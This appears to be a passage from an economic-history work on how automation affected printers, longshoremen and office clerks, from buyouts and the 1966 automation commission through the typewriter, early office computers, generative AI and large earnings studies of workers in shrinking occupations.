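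Timing probably explains much of the difference. The Daily News had shown that it could publish without printers in an emergency, but the two New York papers still had to convert their composing rooms, and a long stoppage would have been expensive. News International had built a new plant and found another workforce before the strike began. It no longer needed the printers' consent, so they had to seek compensation after losing most of their bargaining power.

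### What the buyouts changed

Among hand compositors and telephone operators, older workers had lost the most. Buyouts reversed this for longshoremen and printers. The oldest could retire with extra money, and the middle-aged kept their pay even when there was little for them to do, but young people lost the chance to enter these occupations.

The trade lost few openings each year, but the loss was lasting. If 3% of the 1,785 New York printers had left each year and the newspapers had replaced them, they would have hired about 54 recruits a year, or nearly 600 over the eleven years of the contract. The people who would have filled those jobs were never hired, so nobody had to dismiss them and they had no vote on the contract.

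How much they lost depended on what other work they could find. New York gained 321,500 jobs between 1955 and 1969, and by 1969 its unemployment rate was 3.1%. Employment in air transport nearly doubled, more than replacing the dock jobs lost in those years. Many manual workers were glad to see their children go into offices, though printers and longshoremen still encouraged theirs to follow them into the trade while it had jobs. People who came of age in the 1960s may have lost little by missing out on the docks. The 1974 contract closed the composing rooms to newcomers just as the city's economy was plunging, so those who came later had fewer alternatives.

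The loss probably also varied by race. As factories left the city, Black and Puerto Rican newcomers found it harder to get the industrial jobs that had helped earlier arrivals move up. Closing the docks and composing rooms to recruits removed more of these jobs. Freeman gives citywide totals but does not trace the later careers of would-be printers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Workers already in these jobs also lost something, because a guarantee protected their income but not the skill or independence of their work. Some longshoremen found the container terminals dull. Their unions also lost the ability to stop production. The new equipment let the News and the Post publish during strikes, and Freeman thinks this made possible those papers' attacks on their unions two decades later. The guarantees could remain valuable, however. After the Detroit newspaper strike of the 1990s,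 about 90 printers there still had lifetime job guarantees, and their union, the CWA, reported that the employers offered each of them $70,000 to retire early.

### The 1966 commission on automation

Buyouts did not help workers who lacked the bargaining power to win them. In August 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to assess how technology would affect jobs over the next ten years, identify who was most likely to lose work, and recommend ways to share the costs. Its fourteen members included the car workers' leader Walter Reuther, the IBM chairman Thomas Watson, the economist Robert Solow and the civil rights leader Whitney Young.

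Many Americans feared that automation was causing permanent mass unemployment. The commission rejected this in its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), whose best-known sentence is "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It found that output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 3.2% a year since 1947, compared with 2% in the decades before, an increase but not a revolutionary one.

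The argument rests on simple arithmetic. If workers produce more per hour and more people want jobs, total output must grow fast enough to employ them all. Unemployment stays steady when

growth in output = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − decline in average hours

From 1953 to 1960, output grew by only 2.4% a year. The commission calculated that 2.8% would have stopped unemployment from rising. After 1960, growth of more than 4.5% a year brought unemployment down from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965, while technology kept advancing. The commission concluded that weak demand had caused the high unemployment of the 1950s, and that tax cuts and public spending could cure it.

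This is good evidence about the national total. Conversable Economist (2014) notes that unemployment was about 5.0% when President Johnson signed the law and 3.8% when the report appeared. But the commission argued that technology helps to determine who loses work, while total demand determines how many people are unemployed and for how long. It also found that workers with little education were at "the back of the line" for new jobs.

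For people who lost work or could not find any, it proposed:

- public jobs, with the government as employer of last resort
- a minimum income for every family
- free education for up to fourteen years, and retraining throughout life
- a national computer system to match workers with vacancies
- permanent help for families who wanted to leave declining areas
- study of a scheme to insure private pensions

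The commission praised collective bargaining as a way to manage change but recognised how much depended on having a particular job. Laid-off workers often lost health insurance and pension rights along with their wages. Seniority could protect some workers but could not create jobs for the rest. Members could not agree on shorter working hours, which the president had specifically asked them to consider. Reuther and four others endorsed the report but thought it lacked urgency. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that much of the report's economics had been familiar for twenty years and found its omissions more surprising.

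Faster growth was not enough for everyone, as the case of cotton shows. The commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in his introduction that farm technology had pushed many Black workers out of the countryside. They reached the cities when jobs were scarce and factories needed fewer people for the unskilled and semi-skilled work they could have done. The country had 700,000 fewer factory production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War. The commission warned that unless Black workers could enter growing occupations faster than before, their high unemployment would continue or rise. It called for stronger laws against discrimination, and asked employers to recruit in Black, Mexican-American and Puerto Rican neighbourhoods and to drop unnecessary hiring requirements.

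## Office clerks from the typewriter to AI

Office clerks rarely had the bargaining power that won guarantees for longshoremen and New York's printers, but for most of a century they had little need of it. From the 1880s machines took over one clerical task after another, but paperwork grew so fast that employers kept hiring clerks. Since about 1980 clerical occupations have fared differently. Typists have almost disappeared. There are fewer bookkeeping clerks, but they are better paid, while inventory clerks have grown in number and are now worse paid. Bank teller employment held up through three decades of cash machines, then fell by more than a third.

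### Copying clerks and the typewriter

Before the typewriter, a clerk wrote each letter and its file copy by hand. Most clerks were men, although an early advice book told women they could sell copying at three to four cents per hundred words. A typist with carbon paper could make the letter and its copies at the same time. An early advertisement promised 30 to 60 words a minute, more than twice the speed of a pen. Businesses were slow to adopt typewriters at first. *Keys to Upward Mobility* (Rashid, 2025) reports that Remington had sold only 1,200 by 1882, eight years after the first went on sale, but sold 14,000 in 1887, mainly to businesses.

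The table below takes its figures for all American clerical workers from the Early Office Museum's *Early Clerical Workers*. Its figures for typists, a category that includes stenographers and secretaries, are Rashid's census counts.

| Year | Clerical workers | Women | Typists | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 150,000 | 4% | 1,900 | 12% |
| 1900 | 708,000 | 30% | 106,900 | 75% |
| 1910 | 1,524,000 | 38% | 340,400 | 78% |
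| 1920 | 2,838,000 | 49% | 668,400 | 87% |
| 1930 | 3,739,000 | 53% | 984,500 | 92% |

The 1880 figures for typists are unreliable because the occupation was tiny. Margery Davies, in *Woman's Place Is at the Typewriter*, estimates that women made up 40% of typists that year. By 1920 typing was the third most common job for American women, after domestic service and teaching, according to the Labor Department's *100 Years of Working Women*.

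Women moved into clerical work mostly by filling new jobs rather than replacing men. The number of men in clerical jobs rose from about 72,000 in 1870 to nearly 1.8 million in 1930, while women took a little over half of the new jobs. Rashid concludes that the typewriter replaced very few existing workers. But the census counts can't show whether a man of 50 whose main skill was his handwriting found another job. Some men lost their jobs to cheaper workers, with no machine involved. Davies mentions a New York merchant of the 1860s who replaced a bookkeeper paid $1,800 a year with a woman paid $500.

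Historians disagree about how much the typewriter helped bring women into office work. Davies thinks it only made their entry easier, because nobody yet thought of typing as a man's job. In this view, the main causes were the growth of large companies, which needed far more records and letters, and a shortage of educated men, who could aim for management or the law. More girls than boys were finishing high school, and women worked for less. The best evidence for Davies is that women also entered clerical jobs that did not involve typing. They were under 6% of bookkeepers, cashiers and accountants in 1880, 29% in 1900 and just over half in 1930. Office machines may have helped there too. In Marketplace's *How the typewriter propelled women into the office* (2021), the economic historian Elyce Rotella mentions the adding machine alongside the typewriter. The adding machine totalled the figures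 a clerk keyed in, so the work needed less practice in arithmetic.

Rashid gives the typewriter a much larger role. The study uses the industries each county had before the typewriter, and the number of typists those industries later hired nationwide, to predict how many typists the county would gain. For each increase in typists equal to 1% of a county's 1880 workforce, the share of women in paid work rose by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points. Rashid calculates that without the typewriter, 1.7 million fewer women would have had or sought paid work in 1920.

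That estimate is nearly three times the number of women who were typists that year, so most of the effect would have to be indirect. For example, Rashid finds that the new office jobs went mainly to young, single, white women born in the United States, and that Black women entered domestic service to do the housework that white women had left. The estimate may still be too high, because the industries that hired the most typists, such as insurance, were also hiring other clerks. It probably includes some of the general growth of offices that Davies emphasises.

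### What the first office computers did

A clerk preparing a payroll by hand looked up each employee's rate, multiplied it by the hours worked, subtracted tax and other deductions, updated the year's totals and wrote out the payment. By the early 1950s large offices did parts of this on punched-card machines, and clerks carried the cards from one machine to the next. An electronic computer kept the rates and totals on magnetic tape, read in the week's hours, and did the lookups, arithmetic, record-keeping and printing in one run.

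Billing worked in much the same way. For an electricity bill, the computer subtracted the old meter reading from the new one, applied the tariff, added any unpaid balance and printed the result. Keypunch operators still punched the new figures onto cards, and clerks still dealt with errors and complaints.

*Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg, 1960) reports on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' visits to 20 large offices that had installed such computers between 1954 and 1956. One manufacturer had needed five days to prepare the pay of 2,000 employees and now prepared the pay of 4,000 in two, cutting the time per employee by 80%. An insurance company cut the time for each premium bill by 64%. A chemical company moved records that had filled 12 filing cabinets onto nine reels of tape, which fitted in one drawer. These are the companies' own examples, and the times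 show how long a job took from start to finish, not how many hours of labour went into it.

### What happened to the clerks

The 20 offices belonged to some of the largest American corporations, including seven insurers. These corporations were more than half of the companies then using large computers for clerical work. Weinberg's team followed about 2,800 employees in the units whose work moved to the computer, from six months before installation to a year after.

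| Situation a year after installation | All | Under 45 | 45 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same position | 53% | 49% | 68% |
| New position in the same unit | 20% | 21% | 14% |
| Moved to another unit | 12% | 12% | 10% |
| Left the company or on leave | 15% | 18% | 7% |

The affected units shrank by about a quarter, but the companies laid off only nine people, all under 45. In all, 427 employees left or took leave, most of them by choice, and 331 moved to other units. Together they made up 27% of the original group, enough to account for the whole reduction. Many of those who quit were young women, and Weinberg presumed they were leaving to become housewives.

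Managers had planned for this. Introducing a computer took nearly three years on average, so they could stop filling vacancies long before it was in use. Some scheduled overtime instead of hiring, or hired married women as temporary staff so that permanent employees could take over their jobs later. Most offices maintained the pay of anyone they moved to a lower grade. One company that was eliminating jobs offered about 30 employees a transfer to an office in another city. Only about a quarter accepted, and the company later found other posts for the rest.

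The loss therefore fell mostly on temporary and part-time staff and on people outside the offices who would otherwise have applied for jobs there. Total employment at 17 of the offices grew by 7% between 1953 and 1957, while clerical employment nationwide grew by 15%. The gap suggests that computers slowed hiring, although the national figure covers very different industries.

Few of the clerks moved into the new computer jobs. The offices created 915 such jobs and filled more than 80% of them from their own staff, but only 52 went to people from the affected units. Most of those people had been doing administrative, accounting or tabulating-machine work. The typical new programmer was a man between 25 and 34 with some college education. Employees over 45 kept their positions more often than younger ones, partly because of seniority rules, but only six of them moved to the computer unit.

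Weinberg warned that the timing was fortunate, because the economy was growing, most of the companies were in expanding industries, and enough people quit to make layoffs unnecessary. One company dismissed clerks at the end of 1958, after its business had contracted and the study period had ended. By then, the computers had affected only about 5% of the offices' staff. In 1963 the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed more than 400 insurance companies, which employed nearly 90% of the industry's workers, and expected computers to affect office jobs significantly in many parts of the economy.

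### Typists, bookkeepers and bank tellers today

It was right, though the effect took decades. The latest official figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*, from August 2026. The Bureau expects total American employment to grow by 3.5% over the same ten years.

| Occupation | Jobs, 2025 | Projected jobs, 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word processors and typists | 40,400 | 26,500 | −34% |
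| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | 98,200 | −25% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 159,600 | 134,300 | −16% |
| Bank tellers | 339,200 | 294,500 | −13% |
| Shipping, receiving and inventory clerks | 827,700 | 765,000 | −8% |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 1,889,800 | 1,775,700 | −6% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | 1,446,800 | −6% |
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | 2,524,100 | −5% |

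Word-processing software let people correct a document without retyping it, and personal computers put a keyboard on every desk, so managers began to type their own letters. By Bessen's standard, this is closer to self-service than to automation, but it still eliminated the typist's job. Secretaries' jobs lasted much better because they also arranged meetings, answered calls and dealt with visitors.

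File clerks are not on the Bureau's list of the 30 occupations it expects to lose the most jobs by 2035. It expects them to lose fewer than about 13,000, perhaps because few file clerks are left.

Bank tellers are the best-known case of an occupation that seemed to survive its machine. Cash machines spread through American banks from the 1970s and took over the commonest counter transactions. Yet the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Bessen's explanation is that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. By his figures, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Together these changes would have multiplied the number of urban tellers by

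13 ÷ 20 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93

which is a fall of about 7%. New branches replaced most of the lost work, then, but on these figures not all of it. Banks also had another reason to expand, because states and then Congress were lifting restrictions on where they could open branches.

Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, but online and mobile banking removed most reasons to visit them. Banks closed branches, and by 2025 the country had nearly 40% fewer tellers than in 2010. Anyone studying tellers in 2005 would have concluded that automation had not harmed them.

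### Why some clerks' pay rose and others' fell

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers could take over, but their pay and their numbers moved in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, give these figures for the United States, with pay adjusted for inflation:

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
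|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1,620,000 | 1,110,000 | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 538,000 | 1,480,000 | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The Bureau's count of 1.53 million bookkeeping clerks in 2025 comes from a different source, so it does not mean that the occupation has recovered since 2018.

Autor and Thompson attribute the contrast to the kind of tasks that computers removed. Every job combines tasks that need training with tasks that almost anyone can do, and a worker must be able to do all the tasks that remain after automation. In their later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they describe how accounting software took over the easy part of the job, filing and basic arithmetic. Reconciling accounts and solving problems remained, so fewer people qualified and those who did earned more. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock-control systems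 took over the difficult part, tracking and pricing. Counting and stocking remained, so more people could do the job and employers could pay less.

To test this on other occupations, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that did not depend on their own opinion of each job. They used the words in official task descriptions, on the assumption that expert tasks need specialised vocabulary. A standard index of how common a word is gives

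index = 10 × (log₁₀ *U* + 4)

where *U* is the number of times the word appears per million words of school and college reading, reduced if it appears in only a few subjects. The word "color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which makes "luminance" about a thousand times rarer. They subtracted the index from 100, so that rare words score high, and averaged the words in each task and then the tasks in each occupation. Finally they rescaled the results so that the average occupation in 1980 scored 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread, was 1. On this scale electricians score 0.91 and proofreaders −0.41.

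They then compared the tasks listed for each occupation in 1977 and 2018. File clerks show how the calculation works. Their tasks in 1977 averaged 0.22. The 13.2% of tasks that later disappeared, such as operating a keypunch, averaged −1.55, so removing them raised the average by

0.132 × (0.22 + 1.55) ≈ 0.23

New tasks, such as entering file numbers into a computer, made up 5.3% of the 2018 list and averaged −4.79, against 0.51 for the whole list. Adding them lowered the average by

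0.053 × (0.51 + 4.79) ≈ 0.28

The two changes nearly cancelled out, and a file clerk's work became very slightly less expert.

Measuring expertise by vocabulary produces some odd results. "Mop" is a rare word in print, so Autor and Thompson adjusted the scores using a list of 3,000 words that American nine- and ten-year-olds know. Managers' tasks score too low because officials describe them in vague, ordinary words. Still, the measure predicts pay well, even among occupations whose workers have similar education.

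Across 303 occupations, a rise of one standard deviation in expertise was associated with about 18% higher pay. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade was associated with about 5% lower employment. By contrast, occupations that gained tasks tended to gain both jobs and pay. These are averages, and individual occupations varied widely. The change in expertise alone accounts for only about 2% of the differences in employment growth between occupations.

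Changes in demand could also explain the employment result. Autor and Thompson assume that when software makes an occupation's work cheaper, customers buy enough more of it to keep employment from falling, as happened in cotton weaving but not in bottle making. They accept that demand may not have grown that much. That seems likely for bookkeeping, since a firm needs only one set of books however cheap they become. Demand may also explain some of the growth in inventory clerks, because online shopping led to many more warehouses. Pay is better evidence for their theory, because if demand for bookkeepers had simply fallen, their pay should have fallen behind other people's.

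Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39%, but Autor and Thompson's figures imply that average American pay rose by roughly 25% over the same period, so the clerks gained only about a tenth on the average worker. Inventory clerks fell behind the average worker by about 30%. The bookkeepers of 1980 did not necessarily get better pay, because when employers cut the least skilled jobs, average pay for the rest is higher even if nobody gets a raise. Weinberg had noticed this in the 1950s, when offices left low-paid routine jobs unfilled and the average grade of their staff rose slightly. Autor and Thompson looked for both actual raises and this change in the mix of jobs, but could not separate the two with confidence.

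Their theory does not fit occupations in which machines took over nearly all the work. In four occupations, including telephone operators and office machine operators, employment fell far more than the change in expertise would predict. The model assumes that every occupation keeps some work only people can do, but these four had little such work left.

### Who lost as offices computerised

Women were the most exposed because they held most of the routine office jobs, including 93% of typist and secretary jobs in 1940. If they still held nine in ten typing jobs around 1980, when they worked 36% of all paid hours, their exposure ratio for the loss of typing (their share of those jobs divided by their share of paid hours) was about 2.5. The better jobs that computers created in the 1950s went mainly to men, as the technicians' jobs had in the telephone industry.

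The share of clerical workers with a college degree rose from about 10% in 1980 to about 23% in 2018, according to Autor and Thompson's data. Some of that increase reflected rising expertise, but the share among all workers rose slightly more in percentage points, from 20% to about 36%. The increase is therefore weak evidence that clerical employers in particular had raised their requirements.

The best evidence on how the effects varied by place comes from a 2013 study by the economists David Autor and David Dorn, which compared American local labour markets. Places that relied most on routine office and factory work in 1980 adopted computers faster. Workers without college degrees also shifted more from routine jobs into low-paid services, such as cleaning and food preparation, in these places than elsewhere. The youngest would-be telephone operators similarly found jobs in restaurants.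 However, the study follows places rather than people, and it covers factory workers as well as clerks.

### Generative AI and clerical jobs, 2025–2026

Earlier software could do only what a programmer could write down as rules. Language models learn from examples, so they can draft a reply to an angry customer or pick the relevant figures out of a badly laid-out invoice.

The clearest positive findings are about the work itself. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service department, found that agents who used AI served customers faster and got better ratings, and that the ratings gap between stronger and weaker agents narrowed. Customers were no less likely to come back with the same problem. The experiment did not measure employment, but a company whose customers return just as often will save less labour than one might expect from the faster conversations.

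The most widely cited negative finding comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI with those in less exposed ones. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (September 2025) gives the relative fall in employment as 13%, while *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (May 2026) gives it as 16%. Because these figures are relative to less exposed occupations, employment itself did not necessarily shrink by that much.

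Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a loss of customers. But interest rates were also rising steeply when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and their method would not remove the effect if higher rates hurt some occupations more than others within the same firm. In 2025 research summarised in the May 2026 paper, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment in firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors, not because more people left.

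In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), the decline in young workers' jobs was in office support and customer service, not in the technical occupations where AI had improved the most, and clerks account for much of it. Total employment in exposed occupations fell by an estimated 1.9%, but the margin of error extends from a fall of about 4.7% to a rise of about 0.9%.

Several researchers have found no effect. Chandar (2025), also summarised in the May 2026 paper, found no systematic difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations in the US government's monthly household survey. The September 2025 review found no sign of a broad change in the labour market up to then. Both results are compatible with the payroll finding, because workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce.

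The economist Gad Levanon thinks some null results reflect poor measurement. Researchers usually rank occupations by an exposure score, an estimate of how many tasks AI could do, and these scores rate much professional work at least as high as clerical work. In federal figures for 2025, released in May 2026, clerical and sales jobs fell sharply while much professional and managerial employment grew faster. One of the two scores Levanon tested had a weak positive correlation with job growth (0.28), and the other had almost none. A study that groups lawyers with data entry keyers as "exposed" could miss job losses among the keyers. But clerical jobs were declining long before ChatGPT, so the 2025 fall does not prove that AI is the cause.

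Unemployment among American office and administrative workers has risen only a little, from 3.6% in June 2025 to 4.0% in June 2026, and is still below the rate for all workers (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). But the government classifies the unemployed by their last job, so this rate excludes many of the people most likely to lose out, such as graduates who have never had an office job.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office employment to decline slowly. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reported in August that the Bureau forecasts 752,100 fewer office and administrative jobs by 2035, partly because of AI, and 926,700 more jobs in professional, scientific and technical services, partly because of demand for AI. That is a loss of about 75,000 office jobs a year. The Bureau also expects about 1.7 million office openings a year as people leave these occupations, so employers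 could make the whole reduction by leaving about 4% of vacancies unfilled. Most current clerks would then keep their jobs, as they did in the 1950s, and the loss would fall on people applying for their first job.

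## Large studies of workers in shrinking occupations

Economists can now use government earnings records to study what usually happens to workers when an occupation shrinks, which famous cases such as hand spinning can't show. The records let them follow very large numbers of workers across nearly all occupations, including the many whose decline nobody wrote about. In Sweden, the average worker in a shrinking occupation lost only a few per cent of career earnings. Who lost most depended on the kind of technology and on whether people left their jobs gradually or were dismissed.

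### Occupations that shrank in Sweden

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) followed 877,324 Swedes who were aged 25 to 36 and in work in 1985. It compared the total earnings and years of employment from 1986 to 2013 of people whose occupations had shrunk with those of people whose occupations had not.

Edin and colleagues used American figures to decide which occupations had shrunk. They compared the 1986–87 and 2018–19 editions of a US Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook that gives the number of jobs in hundreds of occupations, picked out those that had lost more than a quarter of their jobs, and matched them to Swedish job codes. The handbook makes some distinctions that the later Swedish codes do not, such as between typists and secretaries. Using another country's figures also reduces the risk that some purely Swedish event had affected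 both the number of jobs and the earnings. In 1985, 13% of Swedish employees worked in occupations that later shrank, such as typist, seamstress and machine fitter.

If people had seen the decline coming, the most able might have avoided these occupations, and those who remained would have earned less anyway. The old handbook also printed a forecast for each occupation. By adjusting for these forecasts, the study in effect compares occupations that experts in the mid-1980s had expected to do equally well, some of which then shrank unexpectedly. It also adjusts for sex, age, education, county and pay in 1985. Men in the shrinking occupations had scored lower on the Swedish army's tests for conscripts, but the gap almost disappeared after these adjustments, which suggests that the comparison is fair.

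| Loss over 28 years | Average worker | Lowest-paid third of each occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 2–5% | 8–11% |
| Employment | 1–2% (about 2 to 6 months) | 5.5–6.5% (about 14 to 17 months) |

For the average worker, the higher figures come from comparing people with similar backgrounds. The lower ones come from also allowing for the forecasts and comparing people in similar occupations and industries. The average earnings loss was roughly one or two years' pay at the 1985 level.

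Edin and colleagues think these figures probably overstate the loss, because they measure a gap between two groups. If technology cost the first group 2% of its earnings and raised the second group's by 1%, the gap would be about 3%. The estimate could instead be too small if workers crowded into similar occupations, but when the researchers left out the groups of occupations where this was most likely, the estimated loss rose only slightly, to 3–6%.

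Most people avoided large losses by changing occupation. Only 29% of the whole sample still worked in their 1985 occupation in 2013, and people in shrinking occupations were 4.5 to 11 percentage points less likely to have stayed than similar workers in other occupations. For every 10% that an occupation's employment fell behind, its original workers lost about 1% of their career earnings but were 7% to 10% less likely to remain in it.

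Sweden's strong unions and heavy spending on retraining may have helped limit the losses, although an earlier version of the study found similarly modest, if less certain, losses in the United States. The yearly losses were larger during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s, just as American compositors had suffered most when the Linotype spread during the slump of the 1890s.

### Why the lowest paid lost more

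The simplest economic theory predicts instead that the highest earners in a shrinking occupation should lose the most. Edin and colleagues explain this with typists who could become cashiers. The best typists earn a lot, and few of them would be equally outstanding as cashiers. They would therefore lose more by switching than the worst typists, who earn little and so give up little even if they become badly paid cashiers.

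The theory fits the Swedish results better if changing jobs is hard, and harder for people who would be less good at the new job. A weak typist who would also make a weak cashier may search for months before anyone hires her, while the best typists can leave as soon as they see the trade declining. In shrinking occupations, people in the lowest-paid third did spend about 63 more days registered as unemployed between 1992 and 2013, an increase of about 20%.

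However, registered unemployment and state retraining account for only about a fifth of the employment these workers lost. For the rest of that time, they may have been looking for work without registering, training privately or out of the labour force. Unemployment figures would therefore miss most of the loss in this group.

### Matching patents to American workers

Kogan and colleagues started from individual technologies rather than from occupations that had already shrunk. They used the language model GPT-4 to sort the tasks in each American occupation's official description into routine and non-routine. They then selected "breakthrough" patents, the top 10% by a measure that favours patents unlike earlier ones and similar to later ones.

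To match a patent to an occupation, they turned each text into a list of numbers that represents the meanings of its words, with more weight on distinctive words. If *P* is the list for a patent and *T* the list for an occupation's routine tasks,

similarity = (*P* · *T*) ÷ (|*P*| × |*T*|)

The similarity is highest when the two texts use words with much the same meanings. They adjusted for changes in how people write patents, set the lowest 80% of scores to zero and added up the rest for each year. A worker's exposure was then

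exposure = share of tasks that are routine × log(1 + sum of the similarity scores)

The sum includes only patents granted to firms in the worker's own industry, so clerks doing the same job in different industries can have different scores. Kogan and colleagues call technologies that match routine tasks labour-saving, and those that match non-routine tasks labour-augmenting. Patents for automated parking payment matched the routine work of car park attendants, while a patent for estimating construction costs matched the non-routine work of architects. A patented method of copying DNA counted as labour-augmenting for biochemists but labour-saving for laboratory technicians.

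The researchers linked these scores to social security earnings records for workers aged 25 to 55, with about 2.8 million yearly observations between 1981 and 2016. Being in the top tenth for labour-saving exposure, rather than the middle of the range, reduced a worker's earnings over the next five years by 2.2% to 2.9%. By comparison, five-year earnings growth fell by 5.2 percentage points in the Great Recession.

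A few people lost much more than the average. The same increase in exposure raised the chance of leaving an employer and suffering a large drop in earnings by 1.1 percentage points, from about 17%. People who left this way typically earned about 60% less than before over the five years, and they account for roughly half of the average loss.

Among workers in the same exposed occupation, age, education and relative pay did little to predict the percentage loss from labour-saving technology. But exposure was concentrated in occupations with middling pay, and office workers were among the most exposed white-collar workers.

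By contrast, a similar rise in exposure to labour-augmenting technology increased total pay in the affected jobs by 9.1% over ten years, mainly because employers hired more people. Yet incumbents' earnings fell by 1% to 1.7% over five years, while newcomers earned more than comparable incumbents had. Incumbents aged 25 to 35 lost almost nothing. Most of the loss fell on older workers and on those paid more than colleagues in the same occupation and industry, and the best-paid 5% lost 4.6%. Kogan and colleagues think these highly paid workers had earned more partly because they had mastered the old technology, a skill that was worth less once a new one arrived.

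Innovation also partly offset these losses. Among workers with the same direct exposure, earnings grew faster in industries with more of either kind of innovation. An office worker could lose earnings to software designed to do her tasks but recover some of the loss because her industry was growing.

### Whether the lowest or the highest paid lose most

The lowest paid lost most in Sweden, while the highest paid lost most in part of the American study. Both studies rank workers against others in the same occupation, so the contrast is not simply due to different definitions of low pay. The results differ mainly because they concern different technologies. The highest-paid Americans lost from labour-augmenting inventions, which usually increased employment in the affected jobs. Edin and colleagues would have put most such occupations in their comparison group, because those occupations did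 not shrink.

An earlier version of the American study, *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, used a single measure that seemed to mix the two kinds of technology, and found displacement among both the lowest-paid and the highest-paid workers. The researchers interpreted this to mean that machines took over the tasks of low-paid workers, while the highest-paid lacked the skills to use the new technology.

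This still leaves a difference. American workers at every pay level lost about the same percentage of their earnings to labour-saving technology, while in Sweden the lowest-paid third lost two to four times as much as the average. This may be partly because the Swedish study covers 28 years, long enough for repeated spells without work to add up, while the American one covers only five. The American sample also includes only people with a strong attachment to the labour force, so it leaves out some of the most vulnerable. Even in this sample, workers paid less than their peers were somewhat more likely after labour-saving innovation to be forced out of their industry or to go three years without earnings. Neither study tests these explanations, but they suggest that the two results may reflect the same process over different periods rather than contradict each other.

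### Workers at Dutch firms that automated

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) identifies when individual Dutch employers automated, using an annual survey in which firms report their spending on outside automation services, such as self-service checkouts and warehouse systems. It defines an automation event as a year in which this spending, as a share of the firm's costs, was at least three times its average in other years. Of 35,567 firms, 10,422 had at least one such year between 2000 and 2016.

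Firms that automate tend to grow at different rates from those that do not, so simply comparing them would mislead. Bessen and colleagues instead used the timing of automation in a difference-in-differences study of employees who had been at their firm for at least three years. The published version, *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (2025), puts the average loss over five years at 9% of one year's earnings, or just under 2% a year. The loss came from more days without work, not from lower daily pay. The 2020 version found that state benefits replaced only part of the loss.

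Losses were larger for older workers, people with a mid-level education and employees of smaller firms. The researchers found no such losses when firms invested in computers. Similarly, almost no clerks were laid off when the first computers arrived in American offices in the 1950s.

Averages for whole firms combine employees who compete with the machine and those who benefit from it. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, separated these groups in Dutch records from 2009 to 2020. Workers whose tasks a robot could do, such as blue-collar workers in routine jobs, had lower earnings and employment after their firms adopted robots, while other workers gained. A study that did not follow individuals would have made these effects look about twice as large, because the firms that adopted robots already hired people with greater earning potential, especially for the jobs that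 robots did not threaten.

### Older workers

The Dutch and American results differ on age. Older workers lost more when Dutch firms automated, but Kogan and colleagues found that labour-saving technology affected all ages about equally. They suggest the results differ because labour markets work differently in Europe and the United States. Retirement could also explain part of the difference. Automation led more Dutch workers to retire early, and the American sample stops at 55, so it misses most early retirements.

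Retirement mattered in Sweden too. When their occupations shrank, people aged 37 to 48 in 1985 lost about the same share of their earnings as the younger group, but slightly more employment. About half of that lost employment came from retiring earlier. People aged 49 to 60 lost less, probably because most of them retired before the decline had gone far. An older worker may therefore escape a slow decline altogether but do badly if it comes in the last ten years before retirement.

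Kogan and colleagues cite research by Wolfgang Dauth and others in Europe, which found that robots raised the earnings of existing workers but harmed people entering the labour market. The main Swedish and American samples begin with people aged 25 who already had an occupation, so they can't measure the loss to later cohorts who never entered those occupations.

### Gradual decline and sudden dismissal

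Edin and colleagues note that the average loss from occupational decline is generally smaller than the loss from mass layoffs. When an occupation shrinks slowly, employers can rely on attrition, and workers can look for another job while they still have one. A plant closure forces many people to look for work at once in the same place. *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the Dutch study by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, also found that automation displaced far fewer people than mass layoffs did, and more gradually.

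Losing a job can reduce earnings more when the occupation is changing. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) measured changes in the skills that employers asked for in nearly all online American job advertisements. They estimate that technological change, measured this way, explains 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. This does not mean that technology caused 45% of the job losses. A technical illustrator who had worked on paper, for example, might lose her job because her employer went bankrupt. If new jobs in illustration required software she had never used, she might move to a lower-paid occupation where her old skills still counted.

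According to an interview in the Stone Centre's *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, the results depend on people leaving the occupations that had changed most. In Sweden, by contrast, people who left a shrinking occupation did not clearly do better or worse than those who stayed. The two findings are compatible if many of the Swedes chose to change occupations before they had to. Because the job losers they studied had to change at once, Braxton and Taska suggest that encouraging people to retrain while unemployed could help.

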